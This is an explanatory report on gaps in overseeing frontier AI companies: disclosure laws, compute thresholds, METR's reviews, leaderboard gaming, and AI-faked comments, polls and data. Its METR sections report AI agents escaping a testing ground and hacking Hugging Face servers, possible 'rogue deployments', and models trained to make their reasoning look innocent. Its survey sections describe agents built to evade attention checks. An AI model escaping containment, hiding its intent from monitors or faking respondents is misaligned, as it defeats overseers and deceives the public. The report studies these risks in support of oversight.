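The third gap is that regulators have to know about a system before they can ask about it. The federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But an official first has to know that the developer is covered, and the evidence for that is in records she can't yet demand. If a model is public, she has other leads, such as user complaints and researchers' tests. Under New York's registration rule, she can find out which companies to ask, but not what they are running.

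Insiders could disclose capabilities that a company leaves out of its reports, but California protects only whistleblowers whose job includes dealing with the risk of serious incidents, and New York's act doesn't protect whistleblowers at all. Incident reports help only after something has gone wrong.

Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies submit plans for trials before the trials begin. Their evidence comes from reading the laws, so it shows what a company could omit but does not show that any company has done so.

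### What companies could disclose, and why they resist

An earlier version of SB 53 might have made more of this public. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), amendments addressing opponents' concerns removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosures and made the summaries confidential. The amendments also dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

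Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) make a more detailed proposal in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* They list questions about internal models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. A model that customers can use still counts as internal if the developer relies on it for sensitive work such as AI research. Companies would give the public a short summary and give regulators or trusted evaluators the details. They would report every 90 days or whenever their use of these models changed significantly, whichever came first.

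They would start with four questions:

- What worrying behaviour does the company monitor, and how would it respond?
- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones?
- What safeguards are in place?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The full list also includes the question of who has access to the internal models, partly because the answer would show how concentrated control over them is. That question is not among the first four, although it probably matters most for detecting a small group that is gaining power.

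Companies have real reasons for confidentiality. If a developer revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, competitors could guess its strategy and might speed up their own work. A description of the developer's monitoring system could help a hacker or a misbehaving model avoid detection. Pressure to publish embarrassing findings could also make a company less willing to look for them.

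Charnock and colleagues think that summaries, delayed publication and private reports can deal with most of these problems. They accept that such reports are hard to verify without access to the models, but they consider the incentive to mislead weak because a written record could later expose a false claim. That seems too optimistic, because the record deters a company only if somebody eventually learns the truth, and both states excuse false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

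### Why a compute threshold loses value

Training computation is a proxy for capability, and it becomes less reliable as developers find other ways to improve their models. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. If a model takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train this year, an equally capable model would take 5 × 10²⁵ two years later, which is half the threshold in California and New York.

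Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called *distillation*, or let a finished model spend longer on each problem. The two states count the operations used to train a model but not those used to run it. Charnock and colleagues note that extra computation while a model runs can make it far more capable than its training alone would suggest.

Developers can do this without intending to avoid the law, since they all want cheaper training. The threshold can also become too broad, because more companies with unremarkable models will cross it as computing gets cheaper.

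California and New York count the computation from fine-tuning and other later training toward a model's total, so a company can't keep a model below the threshold by dividing the work into stages. New York's original bill also covered models distilled from a very large one if the computation cost more than $5 million, but the amended act does not. The EU can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the threshold.

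An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have set thresholds based on both computation and cost, and let a state agency adjust them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology can only send the legislature recommended changes each year, starting by January 2027. According to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must consider whether outsiders could verify that a developer is covered, which at present they often can't.

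Kwon and Casper discuss rules based on how a company uses a model, such as whether it relies on the model for important work or gives it access to sensitive systems. These rules would match the risk more closely, but regulators would depend on the company's description of that use. A limit on the total computation used to run a model would be easier to check, although it could cover a harmless customer-service system and miss a dangerous research model that runs only briefly.

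### Hiring the staff instead of buying the company

Competition authorities have faced a similar problem with mergers. American law requires companies to notify the government before large purchases of shares or assets. Job offers generally do not count, and neither do non-exclusive licences, which leave the owner free to license the same technology to others.

In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the three founders of Inflection, the start-up that made the chatbot Pi, and most of its staff. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a non-exclusive licence to its models. Inflection remained a separate company, but Microsoft had gained much of what a buyer would have wanted.

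Three competition authorities concluded that the deal was in substance a merger, but only Britain's reviewed it. The Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that a team and its know-how could amount to a business, which gave it the power to review the deal. It cleared the deal because Inflection was not a strong competitor. Inflection's revenue was too low for an automatic review by the European Commission. Seven member states asked the Commission to step in anyway, but they withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled, in another case, that the Commission could not take mergers from countries that lacked the power to review them themselves. Germany's authority could not review the deal because Inflection did too little business in Germany.

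The European definition was based on substance, but a separate revenue threshold still excluded the company. SB 53's rules on internal use also have a revenue threshold, so they could exclude an AI company in the same way.

In similar deals in 2024, Amazon hired the founders of Adept and Google hired the founders of Character.AI. Nvidia made a licensing and hiring deal with the chip designer Groq in December 2025, reportedly worth $20 billion. The US Federal Trade Commission reportedly examined whether Microsoft had structured the Inflection deal to avoid notification, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in January 2026 that the agency would look at such deals more generally.

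Companies can have ordinary business reasons for these deals. A buyer may want the engineers but not the start-up's debts, offices or lawsuits, and the engineers may be ready to leave anyway. The useful test is whether the deal would still make sense without the reporting rule. A large payment for a licence the buyer hardly uses, or emails about staying below a threshold, would suggest avoidance. A desire to close quickly is harder to interpret, because a buyer in a fast-moving industry may want to avoid months of review even if it expects approval.

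A company may keep a model internal because it costs too much to run for customers, isn't finished or would be dangerous in the wrong hands. It is more plausible that the company is avoiding reporting requirements if it splits one project, for no technical reason, into several that each fall just below a reporting threshold, or if it still calls a model experimental after whole departments have come to depend on it. An outsider would need the company's internal records to see either pattern.

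## How much can outside evaluators of AI companies see and publish?

Outsiders who have no legal right to an AI company's records can still ask for them. A team of university researchers does this for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their main model, from the data used to build it to its effects on the economy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, which averaged just over 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024.

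Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computation they used, how people use their models and what effects that use has. Information about computation and usage matters a good deal for judging concentrated power, because it shows who can build the strongest models and who has come to depend on them.

### Why the average fell

The fall from 58 to 40 exaggerates the change in transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that this edition was the first to change the indicators and that it made several of them stricter. A company could therefore lose points even if it published the same information as before.

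The set of companies also changed. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) scored between 14 and 32, and several high scorers from 2024 were no longer included. The nine companies in both editions averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, so roughly two thirds of the fall came from scoring different companies. The stricter indicators account for an unknown part of the other six points.

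The score also depends on how willing a company is to cooperate. In 2024, 74% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, but in 2025 only 30% did. Companies had used these reports to disclose new information, so a company that stops submitting them will probably score lower. Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18, but Mistral wrote its own report in 2024, and the researchers compiled the 2025 one from public information.

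Some declines in disclosure are evident without the scoring. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model with 6 × 10²³ operations and 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. In 2025 it gave neither figure, although it was still one of the three most open companies. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and that Google was late with the documents for Gemini 2.5 despite publicly committing to release them.

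IBM, by contrast, scored 95, the highest in the index's history. It was the only company that let outsiders such as auditors examine its training data. For most of the other disclosures, the researchers could confirm that a company had made a statement but not that it was true.

### One interview in 2025

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tries to check such statements from inside the companies. In 2025 Anthropic asked it to review a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to sabotage the company's work in ways that could lead to catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. It also judged the redactions in Anthropic's report reasonable. They were fairly small, and METR had read the hidden passages.

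METR's questions improved the report. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. Such pressure could teach a model to hide bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

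METR had planned to test Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it managed to interview only one. It could not verify the company's estimates of how much computing had grown between models. A nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic review METR's text before publication, though the company made no changes. METR acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review. Anthropic supplied nearly all the evidence, and a single interview is unlikely to expose a false answer if the employee doesn't know the truth.

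Even with access, METR publicly disagreed with some of Anthropic's reasoning. A review that METR (2026) published in May found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The report relied partly on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions, and the summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the months since the model's release had provided better evidence. Anthropic planned to revise the report.

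### Four companies and a quiet way out

METR also examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together in early 2026. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and to private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

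The companies could redact their own private information but had no right to approve the report as a whole, an improvement on some earlier arrangements. METR stated that none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

However, any company could leave without the public finding out, as long as it did so before approving the use of its information. If six companies joined and the two with the worst results dropped out, the report could be accurate about the other four and still make the industry look much better than it is. Nothing suggests that this happened in 2026, but the agreement would have allowed it.

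METR also acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies led it to push back on relatively few redactions and to leave out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It said it also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. This may have helped persuade four competitors to take part, but readers need those comparisons to tell whether one company is pulling ahead of the others.

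### What Anthropic redacted in November 2026

In its deepest investigation so far, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for concentrated power because a company whose models help build better models could gain a lead that others can't close. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the investigation for eleven weeks, held around fifteen interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

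METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised METR. But the report opens by warning that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

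The main evidence left in public is an index that combines scores from many tests. In METR's preferred analysis, Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Somebody who saw only this evidence could believe that progress had hardly sped up. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that the reasons for thinking AI was mainly responsible were redacted. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and had not seen the full version, so even she had to trust her colleagues' conclusion without seeing those reasons.

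Anthropic deserves credit for allowing the investigation. No law required it to give METR this much access, which METR called "unprecedented", and it let METR publish conclusions that were inconvenient for a company about to sell shares to the public. METR could also list the kinds of evidence it was not allowed to discuss, so readers at least know what kinds are missing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting any report.

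Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. If it has found ways to make research faster, publishing them could speed up a race that many people already consider too fast. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would redact the same passages and give the same reason. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should demand the full report, which would let somebody outside the company check it without showing it to competitors.

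The same investigation showed what private access can reveal about a public statement. In August 2026 Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That factor mattered because the company's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a threshold. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two but added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

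The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it left out the doubt that would have mattered most to a reader. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of that time was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

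### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators who work from documents and interviews need employees who will talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but it did not say what they had done.

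Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident in July. A swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a testing ground and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

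Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator. METR had already published its report on the incident in late August, so the dismissals did not suppress it, though they may affect the next one. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communication about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The firing of the head of the US labour bureau may have worried other statisticians in a similar way.

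### Choosing the best of 27 versions

Companies can also influence how outsiders judge them by choosing what to submit for measurement. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the votes determine each model's rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that a few large developers had tested many private versions of a model on the site and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

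Publishing only the highest score raises the published score even if the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 versions have the same true rating, and chance typically moves each measured rating by about 10 points in either direction. The highest of the 27 measured ratings will on average be about 20 points too high. A developer that submits only one version gets no such advantage.

The site's operators replied that any developer may submit more versions, and that testing helps developers find the one people like best. This is fair if the site discards the test votes and collects new ones after release, because the lucky 20 points then disappear. But a developer may release a different version from the one voters liked. Meta advertised the high rating of an experimental version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation, and the version it released to the public later ranked far lower.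 Singh and several of the other researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies, so they also had a stake in the argument.

### Limiting models by perplexity

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI models may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported that they want AI companies to agree on these limits and to pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. As the yardstick, they suggest *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, following a suggestion from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Companies want their models to look strong on leaderboards, but these limits would give them an incentive to make their models look weaker.

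A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives the two tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity and require new safeguards for any model that goes below it.

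Perplexity takes little compute to measure and applies to any text. Models also don't reach a perfect score on it, as they do on an exam. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable.

The link between perplexity and ability can be weak. Suppose a developer halves every probability its model outputs and spreads the other half thinly over the whole vocabulary. The perplexity roughly doubles, from 4 to about 8, but the top-ranked token stays the same, so the model can produce the same answers. A company facing a limit could manipulate the number this way with almost no effort if it calculated the number itself. An outside tester with access to the model could detect this particular trick.

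Kaplan also objects that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. This can make a model much better at programming, for example, without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Outside testing would not solve this problem, because companies could obey the limit honestly while their models became more capable in ways that perplexity doesn't measure.

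## How well can AI fabricate records, statistics and public support?

Real people cast the votes on Chatbot Arena, even if companies chose which results to publish. It is also possible to fake popular support by sending letters in the names of citizens who never wrote them, or by filling a survey with invented respondents. This was possible on a huge scale before AI could write a convincing letter.

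### Comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing down websites. It received more than 22 million, a record. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021). A group of internet providers and trade associations had paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of the fakes, or about 50 cents each, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). The firms they hired were supposed to collect real comments by offering prizes such as gift cards, but instead made up comments and attached real people's names without their consent. The attorney general found no evidence that the internet providers had direct knowledge of this.

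A 19-year-old student also used software to submit 7.7 million fake comments supporting net neutrality, and investigators could not find the source of another 1.6 million. In total, 9.3 million fake comments supported the rules and 8.5 million opposed them, so counting comments would have revealed very little about public opinion. The FCC repealed the rules by three votes to two.

Most of the fakes were easy to identify afterwards, because the software had only swapped synonyms in a template. Weiss, in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished*, shows how this worked. A sentence with eight parts and three options for each part has

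3⁸ = 6,561 versions

but they all have the same structure, so an analyst who recognises one can find the rest. Only 6% of the comments were unique.

Language models removed this weakness. In October 2019 Weiss took the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and trained it further on real public comments. Over four days, his program sent 1,001 comments to a federal website about changes to Idaho's Medicaid program, which provides public health insurance for people on low incomes. He stopped when they made up 55% of all the comments received, and withdrew them. He also gave 108 people some practice on easier examples, then asked them to tell machine-written comments from others. They classified the machine-written ones correctly 49.6% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing.

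Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes a 2020 experiment in which Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 7,200 state legislators 32,398 emails, some written by students and others by GPT-3. Overall, the response rates differed by only 2%. Legislators answered both kinds about equally often on gun control and health, but were slightly less likely to answer GPT-3's emails on policing, taxes and reproductive rights. A reply doesn't show that an email changed anybody's mind, since some offices try to answer everyone. But the experiment suggests that legislators' staff could rarely tell which emails a machine had written, and today's models write far better than GPT-3.

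In 2017 large numbers of fake comments were already cheap. AI's main contribution is that they no longer look like copies of each other.

### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for over 17 million people in Southern California, voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. Most items on its agenda get fewer than ten comments. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprinted Los Angeles Times investigation, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas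 utility, but he did not say who had paid for the campaign.

The agency's staff contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails, and only five answered. Two confirmed sending a message, and three said they knew nothing about it. Takemura describes other oddities in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several came from the same CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people.

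If those three people remembered correctly, somebody used their names without permission. Of the 172 people the agency contacted, this could have happened to as few as 3 (under 2%), if nobody else was affected, or as many as 170 (99%), if everyone who didn't answer was. Even if the five who answered were a random sample, three out of five would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't a random sample, because a person who learns of a letter she never wrote has more reason to answer.

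It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the emails. GovTech's headline states that it did, but the article says AI's role in the campaign is not clear. CiviClick's founder, Chazz Clevinger, has since denied using AI in this campaign, although he confirmed that the company offers AI tools for personalising messages. A campaigner at the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, doubts the denial. The agency has not concluded that the emails were AI-generated, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*.

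People inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote. Klink said that the platform "made the ultimate difference", but he said so in a sponsored article, where he had reason to exaggerate. The board was also under pressure from almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups, and a federal prosecutor had warned that he would go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Two members changing sides would have reversed the result, so the emails could have been decisive, but nobody has shown that they were.

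A California bill introduced in February 2026, SB 1159, would let public agencies ignore comments generated by AI. That might not have helped here, because sending an email under a stranger's name impersonates the stranger and misleads the agency, whether a person or AI wrote it.

In the San Francisco area, ten people said they had never sent officials the emails against air-quality rules that bore their names. According to Sarwar (2026), in *AI bots are now trying to sabotage public health policies*, researchers found large-scale bot interference in a British consultation on disposable vapes, and they believe it is the first documented case in a formal public health consultation.

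### How many fake respondents could flip a poll?

Kreps and Kriner suggested that legislators who can no longer trust their mail should rely more on polls, but AI can also answer polls. Westwood (2025) built a synthetic respondent to show how well it can do this in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. For each survey, his program gives a language model an invented person's age, income, education, party and home state. The model keeps its earlier answers in memory so that later ones don't contradict them. Another part of the program can imitate a person's reading speed, mouse movements and typing mistakes.

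Westwood's study covered 43,800 answers, mostly from o4-mini, an OpenAI model released in 2025. The main test used 20 *attention checks*, questions designed to catch careless people and simple bots. The model answered each one 300 times and passed 99.8% of the 6,000 attempts. It also declined 97.7% of the time when given tasks that few people could do, such as quoting the Constitution exactly, where success would have suggested a machine.

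One extra instruction was enough to bias the answers. Without it, 86% of the synthetic respondents named China as America's main military rival. When Westwood told the model never to answer negatively about China, the share fell to 12%. Instructions to favour one American party changed the answers about candidates and the president but not the party respondents claimed to support, so a pollster who checked the sample's party balance would not have noticed the bias.

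Westwood then calculated how many biased respondents could have changed the leader in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. The polls had 1,599 respondents on average. In a poll of that size, a lead of one percentage point is

1,599 × 0.01 ≈ 16 people

so 17 additional fake supporters of the other candidate would reverse it. Westwood's answer was between 10 and 52, depending on the poll, which corresponds to leads of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 points. Leads that small were within the margin of error, so a careful reader would have considered the race close anyway. Giving the other candidate a lead outside the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97 fake respondents.

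Reversing a lopsided result takes many more synthetic respondents. In the imagined country where 60% of people oppose a third term for the president, a poll of 1,000 people would find 600 against and 400 in favour. His staff would need to add 201 fake supporters to get a majority, and about one respondent in six would be fake. Synthetic respondents are therefore much better at tipping a close question than at making an unpopular ruler look popular.

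### Why so few have turned up

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that Westwood showed much less than his title suggests. He showed that his program could complete a survey when given the link, but not that it could join a survey panel, keep up a false identity for months, get selected for a poll and escape the panel's own checks. This is a fair objection. Westwood himself wrote that a manipulator would have to create accounts and get them selected for surveys, and he generated most of his answers without the part of the program that imitates human typing.

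They also complain that Westwood withheld his code, but he published the code that generates and analyses the answers and withheld only the scripts that submit them. One of the reply's five writers works for Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research, and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply in May 2026.

Andrew Gordon, the Prolific employee, also led the largest attempt to count AI agents in real surveys, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. It found that among 5,200 respondents recruited through ten platforms, agents made up 1% or less on every platform except Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where the figure was 11–16%. The agents on Mechanical Turk were probably old-fashioned scripted bots, because their answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while AI chatbots that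 the researchers ran on the same survey did better than humans on nearly every measure.

Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detector. In a trial, the detector correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. But in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Westwood said that nobody outside Prolific can verify the results because the company has not given other researchers access to the detector.

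A later study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem. The researchers first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person to find out how often real humans fail them. Some tests were useless because many people failed them, so the researchers kept the five best. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of those five. On Prolific 6% did, which was not significantly different, and on Mechanical Turk 41% did. Some of the online failures may have come from people pasting in text rather than from AI agents.

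Estimates of how many people answer surveys with a chatbot's help vary even more. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found that the share of AI-assisted answers ranged from under 10% to over 80%, but its surveys had only 250 respondents in total. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) has better evidence. It matched the chat histories of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly with 712,930 surveys and other tasks they had completed on Prolific. They had used ChatGPT for 1% of these tasks, and the share had not risen in over three years. 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the cases.

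| Study | What it counted | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Agent Prevalence* | Respondents flagged as AI agents | 1% or less | 11–16% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Respondents who failed at least one of five AI tests | 6% | 41% |
| Xu and Malkin | AI-assisted answers | Under 10% | Over 80% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions that ChatGPT had helped with | 1% | Not studied |

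Money is the most likely reason that capable agents are still rare. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, point out that the people who use agents are survey participants trying to earn a few dollars. Zhang and colleagues asked outside experts to build agents that could evade their tests. The tests caught all six agents whose designers had not seen the survey. One designer who knew every test built an agent that the tests never caught, but it took 22.5 minutes to finish, against 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1.

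Nobody could make a living by faking survey respondents at a cost of $6.23 each. That expense protects surveys against petty fraud but hardly protects them against a government, because a president's staff don't need to make a profit and could fake 52 respondents for $324.

A government would find it harder to get enough respondents into the right poll. Prolific has about 102,000 active workers in the United States. If a pollster picked 1,600 of them at random, the government would need roughly 3,400 accounts on the platform to expect 52 of them in the sample. It would also have to learn which tests the pollster used. It could avoid most of these difficulties by pressuring a polling firm in its own country or by targeting a small panel with weak checks.

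The low average rates are also a poor guide to political manipulation. If 1% of the respondents in a poll of 1,600 are agents run to collect the fee, those 16 will not all favour the same candidate, and their effect will usually be small. But 16 agents given the same instructions and placed in one important poll could change its result without noticeably changing the platform's average.

### Polls with no respondents

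Publishing a poll without asking anyone is cheaper still. A firm called Wedgewood Polls did this during the 2026 American midterm campaign, and The New York Times and other major aggregators included its numbers. In October FiftyPlusOne, one of the aggregators, examined the firm's raw data and asked Wedgewood about what it had found. Wedgewood then admitted that it had no "real data behind the vast majority of our releases", according to *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026). By then AI chatbots and search tools had used the fake pollster in answers about 15 races.

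Neal Rothschild's *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) reports that another firm had confessed in August to faking poll results in two prominent races. Both firms called their actions a social experiment. There is no clear evidence that either used AI to invent its numbers, and faking a headline percentage doesn't require it. AI would be more useful for inventing the individual answers behind the percentage, which exposed Wedgewood.

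### Why invented data used to give itself away

People who make up data tend to get the details wrong. In 2015 the journal *Science* retracted a study that claimed a short conversation with a gay canvasser could have a lasting effect on voters' views on same-sex marriage. David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow had found that the starting opinions in its survey almost exactly matched those in an older, unrelated survey. The later answers looked like the first ones with small random changes added, whereas some real respondents give very different answers from one interview to the next. The survey company that supposedly collected the data also said it knew nothing about the project.

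The number of details grows quickly with the size of the dataset. A survey with 20 questions has

20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs of questions

and the answers in many of those pairs should be related, as income is to rent. Somebody who invents one column at a time will miss most of these relationships.

Data fabricated by AI can contain detectable errors. In 2023, three Italian eye specialists used GPT-4 to invent clinical trial data that made one kind of cornea transplant look better than another. Two experts who examined the data for the journal *Nature* found patients whose names didn't match their recorded sex, too many ages ending in 7 or 8, and no relationship between patients' eyesight before and after surgery.

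Westwood's synthetic respondents avoided many of these mistakes. Those with higher incomes reported higher rents, and the oldest had children but spent no time at children's sports matches. But they were too typical. A real sample contains more people who don't fit the pattern, such as rich people with low rents and party members who dislike their own candidate. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center study, Smith (2026) similarly found that AI-generated survey samples exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

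Testing for missing oddities will probably become less useful. A forger who knows about the test can ask the model to add some, or start from a real dataset and change only the part that matters, as a forger of election results can.

Checks on how the data were produced stay useful for longer. The best single test in Zhang and colleagues' study looked at how respondents typed rather than what they wrote. Another hid an instruction in transparent text, which people can't see but agents may follow because they read the web page's code. But Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, warn that agents may learn to ignore hidden instructions and imitate human behaviour. It is also unclear how well video checks work. Westwood thought that models could easily pass them, while *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites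 an experiment in which 98% of Prolific respondents but only 17% of AI agents passed one.

The most durable checks compare a record with something the forger doesn't control. AI can make a restaurant receipt with a convincing logo, creases and a coffee stain, but it can't put the payment into the restaurant's bank account. Satellite images can be checked in the same way. In 2021 Bo Zhao, a geographer at the University of Washington, and his colleagues used AI to make false satellite images of Tacoma, a city near Seattle, with neighbourhoods that looked like Seattle's or Beijing's. They could detect the fakes by small differences in colour, sharpness and texture, but better image models may remove those differences. A forger still can't change the pictures that other countries' satellites took of the same city in the same week.

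### Governments and fabricated evidence

Some known cases from 2025 and 2026 involve fake authority. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had blocked accounts behind a pro-Russian influence operation that had used ChatGPT. The operation had set up a website for a nonexistent Israeli research institute, according to *OpenAI חשפה* (Ginzburg, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet. The fake institute's site published stolen articles and claimed connections to well-known thinkers such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, a claim that readers could have checked with Fukuyama.

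In May 2025 a White House commission on children's health published a report citing several studies that did not exist. Some of its references contained a marker that OpenAI's software leaves in links, which suggests that somebody used a chatbot to write them. Journalists exposed the false citations within about a week by looking up the studies. The White House blamed formatting problems and corrected the report. This looks more like carelessness than a plan to deceive.

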